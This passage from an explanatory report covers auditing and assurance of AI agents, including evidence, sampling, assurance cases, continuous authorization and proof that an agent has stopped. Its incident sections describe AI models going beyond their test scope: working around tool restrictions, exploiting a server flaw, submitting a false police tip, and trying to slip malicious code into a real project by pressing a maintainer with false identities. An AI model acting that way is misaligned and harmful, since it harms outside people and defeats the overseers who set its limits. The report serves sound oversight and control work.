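The risk to privacy is a more serious drawback. Payment records can include the names of reviewers and sole traders, and a log of everything the agent read could contain much more personal data. A benefits agency's logs might include people's income, health and family circumstances. Investigators would often like to have everything, but data protection law limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long it may keep it.

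Deleting an entry can also break a hash chain. An organisation can avoid this by chaining only the fingerprints and storing the contents separately, so that staff can delete the contents and still check the chain. It should add a secret random value to each record before taking its fingerprint, because otherwise someone could work out a short item, such as an account number, by trying every possibility. Once the contents are deleted, the chain can still show that a record existed, but not what it contained. Tallam therefore expects organisations either to keep enough proof to verify old entries or to accept a date before which they can't verify the full set.

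Record-keeping also changes how people behave. Brandes describes a survey in which Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 practitioners about records kept for accountability. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, choosing favourable categories for events, or falsifying entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

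An outside checkpoint would expose that kind of bulk change, but not a misleading category that someone chose when first writing the record. The firm can reduce the opportunity for mislabelling by having its systems fill in the amount, account, time and rule at the moment of payment. Staff would then write only what the systems cannot record, such as why the finance director accepted a disputed invoice, and an assessor could compare their explanation with the supplier's.

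## How much evidence is enough

Auditors ask whether they have enough evidence (sufficiency) and whether it is relevant and reliable (appropriateness). Both tests come from ISA 500, the international auditing standard on evidence. According to New Zealand's edition, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better. However, more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

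An assessor could not establish who had authorised any payment from ten thousand log lines reading "payment sent, success", because none of them is relevant to that question. A list of approvals would be relevant, but unreliable if the agent had written it.

Relevance also depends on where the assessor starts. An auditor who suspects that a firm has left unpaid bills out of its accounts will not find them by checking the bills it recorded, and should look at later payments and suppliers' statements. Similarly, to find out whether every large payment was approved, the assessor should start with the bank statement and look for an approval for each large payment. Starting with the approvals would never reveal a payment that lacked one. Starting with the dispatcher's list of payments could also miss unapproved payments, because the list would omit any that bypassed the dispatcher.

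Under the standard, evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the firm, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is written down. But an independent source may not know the answer. The bank can confirm that £40,000 left the account, but not whether the finance director had suspended payments to that supplier. Asking staff whether a control works is ordinarily not enough to show that it does. If two sources disagree, the auditor has to investigate why.

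These rules are under revision. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, published a new draft of ISA 500 for comment until 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. It also treats information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied some procedure to it, so the logs that the firm's dispatcher writes would not be evidence until they are tested.

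### Fixing the claim before checking it

Nobody can judge whether a record is relevant until the claim is precise. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed to settle the claim, who writes each one, and that the assessor can obtain them
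- the rule for deciding.

Zhao's rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the assessor names the missing record.

Zhao's worked example is an invented firm that states, "a person approves every external email". The statement gives no policy, period or records, so Zhao rewrites it as an auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7, the rule described earlier on approving the recipient and the exact attachment. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows approval of a whole batch.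 The evidence comes from three logs: one kept by the agent itself, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao then considers the claim under five states of evidence.

| State | What the assessor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings only | Claim undecidable | The settings include an approval step, but do not show what the agent sent |
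| B | Three logs that agree about one email | That email complied | Its recipient and attachment match a grant that a person approved beforehand |
| C | An email to a press address, with a click in the chat window but no grant | Claim contradicted | A complete server log would contain the grant if it existed |
| D | An email with no grant in any surviving record, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | That email undecidable | The grant may have been in the lost log |
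| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The extra email undecidable | The agent may have sent it, or a person using the same account |

Zhao regards it as an error to count the missing grant in state D as a breach, because the grant may have existed even though the records don't show it. The lost log is a failure of record-keeping, which the assessor should report separately. The timing of the loss also matters. If the lost hour had come before the press email in state C, it might also have contained the grant for that email, and the claim would no longer be contradicted.

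State A is probably the most common mistake. A supplier of AI agents may offer a screenshot of an approval setting as proof that people approve everything. The setting shows how the agent should behave, but only records of actual emails can show whether it did.

The invoice firm's control requirement for large payments is already close to Zhao's definition. The firm would need to add a version number and a period, and to name who writes each record. The bank writes the statement, the approvals system records the approvals, and the dispatcher logs its own decisions.

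### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

Zhao also proves what an assessor cannot conclude from certain records. The proofs use the idea of a world, which is one possible history of the period together with the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false, or "contradicted" when the claim is true. Let R(w) be the records that the assessor reads in world w. The central lemma is:

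if R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both

The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves only "undecidable".

Suppose an agent's log for March contains 99 large payments, each with an approval. The agent may have made only those 99, or it may have made a hundredth without approval and left it out of the log. An assessor who reads only the log cannot tell which happened.

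Refuting the claim takes much less. If the records show one payment above £7,500, and a complete approvals log contains no approval for it, the claim is false in every world that fits those records. The other 99 payments make no difference. Supporting the claim is harder, and Zhao derives three limits from the lemma:

- **Coverage:** no sound rule can support the claim if an extra unapproved payment could have happened without changing the independent records. This is always so when the assessor reads only the agent's own log.
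- **Authorisation:** where the policy requires a person to approve the details of each action, no sound rule can support the claim if the independent records fail to show that approval for even one action. An approval that omits the account number is not enough.
- **Integrity and completeness:** if the records fail the coverage condition, then signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's log cannot make up for it. A payment that never entered the log leaves all of them intact.

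These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even with the bank's statement, the assessor needs some reason to believe the agent could not have paid from another account.

The proofs assume a simplified organisation. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave an action out of its records but never records one it did not take. Independent systems, such as the bank's, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. The proofs also assume that when an independent system records an approval from someone's account, that person gave it. This last assumption fails in real firms when colleagues share a password.

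The assumption about invented actions also matters. In the email example, people can use the same account as the agent, so the gateway's record of the press email does not prove that the agent sent it. The proof comes from the agent's own log. A team has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but faulty software could write a false entry, making the verdict of "contradicted" wrong. An assessor should therefore look for an exception that an independent record establishes by itself. Giving the agent a separate account would make this easier.

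Zhao also acknowledges that the records are invented for teaching and that nobody has tested whether assessors who use the method reach better verdicts. Zhao suggests testing this by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often assessors reach the right verdict. Zhao also notes that the method does not establish what an approver understood or settle legal responsibility. It leaves out policies that depend on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information", as well as materiality and sampling, which a professional audit would address.

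### How many payments to check

A person who checks payments by hand can rarely look at all of them, so they usually check a sample. Because "supported" requires evidence about every action, a sample can't support the claim that every payment was right, though one wrong payment in it would contradict that claim. A sample can support the weaker claim that few payments were wrong.

Suppose a share p of the payments is wrong. A random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, and n checks in a row find nothing wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is below p, the assessor needs enough clean checks to make that probability 5% or less:

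n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 divided by p. The table applies it to the firm's 10,000 monthly payments, at £6 a check.

| Claim about the month | Clean checks needed | Wrong payments this still allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% are wrong | 59 | Up to 499 | £354 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong | 299 | Up to 99 | £1,794 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 | Up to 9 | £17,970 |

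The formula is for an unlimited number of payments. The month has only 10,000, so about 2,600 clean checks would be enough for the last row. The other two figures barely change.

The firm could not truthfully make the claim in the last row, because ten of its payments, or exactly 0.1%, are wrong. A sample of 2,995 would almost certainly include at least one of them. With 299 checks, the firm has about a 74% chance of finding no errors, which would let it say that fewer than 1% of payments were wrong. If the assessor finds one error, that claim needs a sample of 473. The firm should choose one of these plans before the checking starts, because an assessor who extends the sample whenever an error turns up gets extra chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence below 95%.

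The calculation also assumes that assessors recognise every wrong payment. If they catch only 80%, as the firm's reviewers do, the 1% claim needs 373 clean checks instead of 299.

A random sample gives large and small payments the same chance of selection. In a sample of 299, the assessor would expect only three of the hundred large payments, even though those hundred account for nearly half of the money. It makes more sense to check all hundred and take a random sample of the rest. ISA 500 allows auditors to combine the two methods, but they cannot project results from payments they chose for their size onto the others, so the results for the hundred large payments are not evidence about the 9,900 smaller ones.

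### Checking every record

A program can compare all 10,000 payments with the firm's other records overnight, which removes sampling uncertainty. ISA 500 allows auditors to examine every item when, for example, there are only a few large items, or when an automated process is repetitive enough to make a full check cost-effective. The firm's large payments meet the first condition, and matching account numbers meets the second.

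Checking every record shows only whether the records meet the rule that the program applies. Even if every payment went to the account in the approved supplier file, the file might contain a fraudster's account, or the goods might never have arrived. A program that looks for duplicates by invoice number will miss a bill sent twice under different numbers. The program could also be faulty, so the assessor should run it on records with known errors and confirm that it finds them.

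The firm could therefore run the program on every payment and have a person check 59 randomly chosen payments against the contract and the delivery note. If all 59 were sound, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the month's payments had a problem that this check would reveal. That result is modest, but it covers problems that the program has no rule to detect.

### Failures too rare to test for

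Samples of past payments support claims about those payments. People often want to know how often a system will fail in future, which is harder to establish. When the acceptable failure rate is very low, they usually cannot find out by testing.

Butler and Finelli made the classic calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

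Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total test time was 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures the system was more reliable, but the ratio had risen to 70. Common faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

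The invoice firm has a much easier target than an aircraft maker but faces a similar difficulty. To be 95% confident that its dispatcher lets through an unsafe payment less than once in a million payments, it would need about 3 million payments without a failure, which would take 25 years at 10,000 a month. To be 95% confident that the failure rate for large payments alone is below 0.1%, it would need 2,995 large payments without a failure, which would take about two and a half years.

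Simulated payments are faster. At a tenth of a second each, 3 million would take about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work when a system receives inputs slowly and testers can run it quickly, which fits a payment system better than a flight controller. But someone or something has to judge whether each result was correct. That is easy for the £7,500 rule, since a program can compare two numbers, but hard when the result depends on whether an invoice is genuine.

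The simulated payments also have to resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that a reliability figure from one setting does not carry over to another. Fraud makes representative testing harder, because fraudsters look for kinds of invoice that the tests left out. Even if the system processes 3 million ordinary invoices correctly, the firm still knows little about how it would handle one designed to deceive it.

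For very low failure rates, the firm needs a different kind of evidence. The dispatcher's rules are short enough for a person to read and check formally, so the firm can prove that they never allow an unreviewed payment above £7,500. It has no comparable way to show that a language model never misjudges an invoice.

### When one test of a control is enough

Auditors sometimes test a control once and then rely on it for years. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, allows this for entirely automated controls, which generally don't break down through human failure. A conventional program also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so one good test of each case shows how the program will handle that case again.

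The auditor must test the control itself because, under the PCAOB's standard, a lack of errors in the accounts does not show that a control works. In most months, for instance, the firm's large payments would all be correct even if nobody had read the invoices.

To test the dispatcher's £7,500 rule, an assessor might submit payments of £7,500 and £7,501 without approval and confirm that the dispatcher holds only the larger. The assessor could also change the account number after an approval to see whether the dispatcher refuses the payment. In later years the assessor can skip these tests only under certain conditions, a strategy the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The table applies those conditions to the dispatcher's rule and to a language model that judges whether invoices look genuine.

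| What the auditor considers | The dispatcher's £7,500 rule | A language model that judges invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor match the control to a defined program? | Yes, a few lines of code | Only partly, because the result also depends on the model's training and instructions |
| Has the control stayed the same since the test? | The auditor can compare the code with the tested version | The vendor may change a hosted model without telling the firm |
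| Do controls over program changes, access and computer operations work, and does someone keep testing them? | The firm runs these controls itself | The vendor runs many of them |
| Are the files and settings it relies on still sound? | The limit and the approvals are easy to inspect | Past invoices or notes that the model consults may change daily |

The PCAOB's standard recommends benchmarking especially for purchased software whose source code the customer cannot change. That reasoning does not hold for a hosted AI model, because the vendor can still change the model and the customer may have no reliable list of the changes.

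The firm could solve part of the problem by paying for a fixed version of the model, but even a fixed version may give different answers to the same invoice. If it passes a certain forged invoice half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the fault. Settings that remove this randomness make the answer repeatable for that invoice, but slightly different wording could still change the result. One successful test is weak evidence that the model will catch the next forgery.

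The firm has to test such a control as it would test a human reviewer, by planting many errors. If the model catches every forgery in a random sample of 59, the firm can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of forgeries of that kind. The firm would have to repeat the test when the model or the forgeries change.

Published scores are a poor substitute for the firm's own test. Zhao reran part of CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that detect when an AI agent has more permissions than its task requires. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. A set of five rules scored 0.654 overall, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every agent. The rules' score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the test data came from, so a buyer who saw only the overall score could not tell whether to expect a result near the top or bottom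 of that range.

### Assurance cases

By this stage the firm has a full comparison of records, a sample, tests of the dispatcher and a measured catch rate for reviewers. An assurance case sets out how this evidence combines to support one conclusion. The UK military's definition of a safety case, an assurance case about safety, begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that together imply it below, and the evidence at the bottom. A good case also records the doubts that remain about each claim.

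In a small example for the payment agent, the main claim is that wrong payments above £7,500 cost the firm no more than £2,000 in an average month.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every payment above £7,500 before it goes out | The assessor matched all 100 such payments on the March bank statement to earlier approvals | April may differ |
| Reviewers catch at least half of the wrong payments | A reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors | Real fraud may be harder to spot than planted errors |
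| No more than one large payment in 1,000 is wrong before review | The firm found one wrong payment among last year's 1,200 large ones | One error is too few to measure the rate well |

The argument is a multiplication. The firm sends out £4 million a month in large payments. If one in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half of those, the average loss is:

£4,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = £2,000

Writing down the doubts shows which part of the case is weakest. The test of the reviewer supports a catch rate of at least 56%, which gives the second claim some margin, but the third claim has none. One error in 1,200 payments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost four in 1,000, and the loss could then be nearly £8,000 a month. The firm found about 120 errors among all 120,000 of last year's payments, which puts the overall rate at no more than about 1.2 in 1,000. It could use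 that lower rate only by assuming that large payments go wrong no more often than small ones, and fraudsters have good reason to prefer large ones. An honest assessor would either change the main claim to £8,000 or state that the £2,000 depends on this assumption.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the wider causes, severely criticised the aircraft's safety case.

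The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, which calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, describes what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence had left the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nimrod crews and engineers took no part, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The document did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

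The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long history does not rule out a rare failure. This history also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and by 2006 the aircraft were older and in heavier use than before.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the aircraft wrote them to satisfy a rule, and auditors examined the process instead of the substance. The most serious criticism is that the writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints several years earlier.

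Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and wanted to reform them rather than abolish them. The review recommended bringing the work in-house, making the documents short and readable, and giving operators a major part in writing them. It also proposed the name "risk case", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had similarly argued that a case should claim that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. Kelly also observed that a safety case needs someone to build it and someone with the skill to challenge it, and that the second person is too often missing.

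The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a different objection, that pressure for this flexible style of regulation often came from the companies being regulated. In a reply published by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), Wilkinson argued that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for companies, and made them take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. That answers the suspicion about motives, but an expensive safety case can still be a poor one, as the Nimrod case was.

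Haddon-Cave defends safety cases from experience, not by comparing accident rates with and without them. His defence is still persuasive on the narrower point that most of the faults lay in who wrote the documents and why. The tendency to argue towards a conclusion is harder to fix, because every assurance case begins with a claim that somebody wants to be true. Changing the name probably helps less than giving a capable person the job of proving the claim wrong. At the invoice firm, the accounts staff who work with the agent could write the one-page case, and an internal auditor could try to fill in the column of doubts.

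## Reassessing after changes and incidents

The invoice firm's assurance case for large payments relies on last year's error rate, a reviewer's test and a comparison with the March bank statement. Suppose the vendor replaces the language model with a new version in May. Everything in the case is still true, but the error rate was measured on a model the firm no longer uses.

Other changes can also make an assessment out of date, such as editing the agent's instructions, connecting it to a new tool or moving the firm to another bank. Some agents also change themselves by keeping notes from earlier work, while their names and access tokens stay the same. An assessment can go out of date even when the agent hasn't changed, for example because fraudsters have started to imitate the firm's suppliers.

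### Valid evidence that no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, asks two separate questions about each piece of evidence. Is it still valid, meaning sound as a record of what it reports? And is it applicable, meaning that present conditions match the assumptions under which it supports a claim? If Xₜ stands for the state of the agent and its surroundings at time t, evidence e counts only if it passes both tests:

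Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

The reviewer's result of catching 16 of 20 planted errors is invalid if the firm discovers that the reviewer had seen the list of errors beforehand. If the reviewer leaves, the result remains accurate for that person's work but does not apply to their successor.

If evidence turns out to be invalid, the firm has to reopen every past conclusion that relied on it. Those conclusions stand if the evidence was valid but has stopped applying, and the firm needs new evidence only from that point on. Evidence can also start to apply again, as last year's error rate would if the firm went back to the old model.

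### From evidence to permitted authority

Access control systems have long been able to withdraw a permission when conditions change, as Shajari acknowledges. Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), adds a record of which evidence justifies the agent's present authority, so that authority shrinks when the evidence no longer supports it. It works in six steps:

1. The principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
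2. The system sets aside any evidence that is invalid or does not apply to present conditions.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports.
4. A risk policy converts those claims into the authority the agent has now, which may equal the ceiling or fall below it.
5. If that authority differs from before, a version number goes up by one.
6. Each approved action carries the version number under which the system approved it, and the enforcement point refuses the action if the number is out of date.

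The version number rises whenever the agent's authority grows or shrinks. Other changes do not advance it, so queued work can continue. ACCA also allows a second version number for changes that affect a single action, such as a reviewer withdrawing an approval. New evidence can restore lost authority, but raising the ceiling takes an explicit decision by the principal or another authorised party.

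Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its owner tested under assumptions about volatility and the quality of market data. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might respond by lowering the agent's position limits, requiring human approval or restricting it to making recommendations.

Suppose the system approved one of the agent's orders under version 41 and the order is waiting in a queue. The disruption then reduces the agent's trading limit, which moves the version to 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would place the order anyway. An enforcement point that compares version numbers would refuse it, and the order would need complete approval under version 42. Nobody edited a policy, so a system that reconsiders approvals only after a policy edit would have missed the change.

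Shajari cites an earlier description of a similar failure by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent still makes the purchase using the old token. OWASP recommends requiring new authorisation for each action and making permissions expire quickly.

Shajari tested a prototype with scripted scenarios in one simulated trading domain. The scenarios covered refusal by default, the loss and recovery of authority as evidence changed, the effect of different policies, and changes the system should ignore. In another scenario, a local gateway refused an out-of-date order before it reached a simulated broker. These tests are evidence that the software follows its design in that domain. They did not cover other domains, or the stronger protection needed when authority changes at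 the moment an action takes effect.

The design also depends on someone declaring in advance what assumptions each piece of evidence relies on, and on the system detecting when an assumption fails. Detecting failures is probably the hardest part for the invoice firm, because fraudsters change their methods without warning and a vendor may not announce a new model.

### The payment agent after a model update

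The finance director has authorised the agent to pay up to £7,500 without review. The vendor's update affects the firm's evidence.

| Evidence | Still valid? | Applies to the new version? |
|---|---|---|
| One payment in 1,000 was wrong last year | Yes | No, because the old version made those payments |
| A reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors | Yes | Probably, unless the new version makes different kinds of mistake |
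| The dispatcher held an unapproved payment of £7,501 | Yes | Yes, because its code is the same |
| All 100 large payments in March had approvals | Yes | No, but it still supports the claim about March |

The claim that only one payment in 1,000 is wrong now has no support. The firm's policy might therefore require a review of every payment above £1,000 until new evidence arrives. That adds 900 reviews a month, at a cost of £5,400, for payments worth £2.7 million in total. The extra reviews pay for themselves if:

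0.8 × error rate × £2,700,000 > £5,400

To restore the £7,500 threshold, the firm needs evidence that the new version gets no more than 2.5 payments in 1,000 wrong. It could run 10,000 of last year's invoices through the new version without sending any money, and have a program compare the results with the correct payments. If the new version makes ten mistakes, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 1.7 in 1,000, which is low enough to restore the threshold. The firm would also have to repeat its tests with planted forgeries.

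The firm must also recheck payments that have been approved but not yet sent. Suppose the dispatcher approves a £5,000 payment at 9:55 under version 7 of the agent's authority, for release to the bank at 11:00. At 10:00 the firm learns of the update and lowers the threshold, which creates version 8. At 11:00 the dispatcher should hold the payment and send it to a reviewer. The £200 payments in the same queue were also approved under version 7, but they pass a second automatic check because their limits have not changed.

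It would be simpler to run the old invoices through the new version before switching to it. The firm should ask for a contract that lets it choose the date of each switch.

### Proving that an agent has stopped

Some faults are serious enough for the finance director to stop the agent altogether. Payments continue until the stop reaches the dispatcher. The agent sends about £48,000 an hour on average, so a five-minute delay would let through about five more payments, worth about £4,000 in total.

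A short-lived token limits that delay to a few minutes, but a faster agent can do more in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, which Shajari cites, instead sets the limit as a number of operations. If the dispatcher had to renew its permission after every ten payments, no more than ten could go out after the finance director's order, however fast the agent worked.

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, September 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, sets out what would show that such an order had worked. Abak objects that systems record "sent" or "stopped" when they have evidence only of something earlier. The draft separates seven facts, which the table applies to the firm.

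| Fact | Evidence at the firm |
|---|---|
| Someone decided to stop the agent | The finance director's order at 14:00 |
| The control system issued an instruction | A log entry with the instruction's number and digital fingerprint |
| The instruction left the control system | A record made at the system's outer edge |
| The dispatcher was one of the components that had to receive it | A list fixed before anyone looks at the replies |
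| The dispatcher received that instruction | A receipt with the same number and fingerprint |
| The dispatcher applied or refused it | The dispatcher's own report |
| Payments stopped | The bank's record of no new payments from 14:05 to 15:05 |

Evidence for one row does not establish the next. The dispatcher's report must also distinguish at least four outcomes: the dispatcher applied the instruction, refused it, processed it without effect, or could not determine the result. A missing report never counts as "applied", but it doesn't prove failure either, because the dispatcher may have stopped the payments and then lost its log. The firm should record that no reply had arrived by, say, 14:10, and check the bank account.

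A firm that runs two dispatchers needs this evidence for each. Even two good receipts do not rule out a third route to the bank, such as a forgotten copy of the token.

A stop does not reverse actions already taken. If the bank accepted a £40,000 payment at 14:03 and the dispatcher applied the stop at 14:05, the payment still went out. The firm has to establish separately what happened to it and may have to ask the bank to recall it.

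Abak's draft defines no record format, and Abak accepts that meeting its requirements would not prove the records true. Keeping all seven kinds of evidence would be a lot of work for an ordinary firm. The last row matters most for payments, and the bank keeps that record anyway.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI developers and testers faced several of these problems in 2026. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases of its Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or a fee, and got around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

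In one automated test, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip.

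The test system lacked an enforced rule against submitting forms on live sites. Anthropic had relied on a list of prohibited actions, which leaves any unlisted action permitted. If the system had let the model read pages but blocked it from sending anything to them, the model could not have submitted the tip, regardless of what the instructions omitted.

The records were good enough to reconstruct the event. Anthropic could quote both the instructions and the text of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their own records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and had never reached them. But neither set of records had prompted anyone to look. The police did not know about the event until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it happened. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which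 they put at two months, "unacceptable".

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that watches tests in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to be online.

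Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The invoice firm's agent might do the same after the dispatcher refuses a payment, so refusals deserve prompt attention.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a more serious incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which agents based on seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

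In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

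AISI had authorised the agents to use the internet, but had not told them to leave real people and organisations alone. It had no technical limit on which sites they could act on, although it already used such controls in all its other evaluations. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to treat going outside the intended scope as the only way to succeed.

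AISI explains that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement may have been right when AISI made it, but the evidence behind it no longer applied to the newer, more capable models.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so an agent could have been acting outside its remit for up to three days.

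The transcripts allowed AISI to check every run, first with automated scans and then with expert readers, and to attribute each of the 19 actions to a model. AISI could also tell the code-hosting site GitHub what to remove and which users to contact. It could not be certain from the transcripts whether the agents were treating their actions as real or as part of a fictional test, but it decided what to fix without settling that question. Other organisations can do the same.

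AISI is adding fine-grained network controls and real-time monitoring, checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) added that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

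### What reassessment costs

Reviewing old records can require a very large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four other cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

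That is about one serious incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. The scan looked for internet access, which is often harmless, so the flags were not all false alarms in the usual sense. Still, people would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read them at one minute each. A model makes such a search possible, but a model from the same family as the agent may overlook the same things.

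The invoice firm faces a smaller version of this trade-off if its vendor can change the model without notice. Suppose that every working day the firm runs 100 randomly chosen old invoices through the agent and raises an alarm if the agent gets any of them wrong. At the normal error rate of one in 1,000, this test will produce about two false alarms a month. If the firm reviews all its middle-sized payments on those days while it investigates, each false alarm costs about £245. If the error rate rises to four in 1,000, the chance of an alarm on any given day is 33%.

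Testing the agent on 1,000 old invoices a day, with an alarm at five or more mistakes, reduces false alarms to about one a year. The chance of noticing the higher error rate on a given day is 37%, slightly better than before. But the agent would process 22,000 test invoices a month, more than twice its real workload. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the vendor charges. Even if false alarms are easy to check, staff who see two a month may stop investigating them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails.

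Continuous reassessment therefore makes most sense where a program can do the checking, as when the dispatcher compares version numbers. Tests that need people are better triggered by events such as a new model, new instructions, a new tool or an incident at another organisation that uses the same model. The firm should also give each test result an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. If AISI's judgement about internet access had expired with each new generation of models, someone would have had to reconsider it before the July test.

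## What risk owners decide

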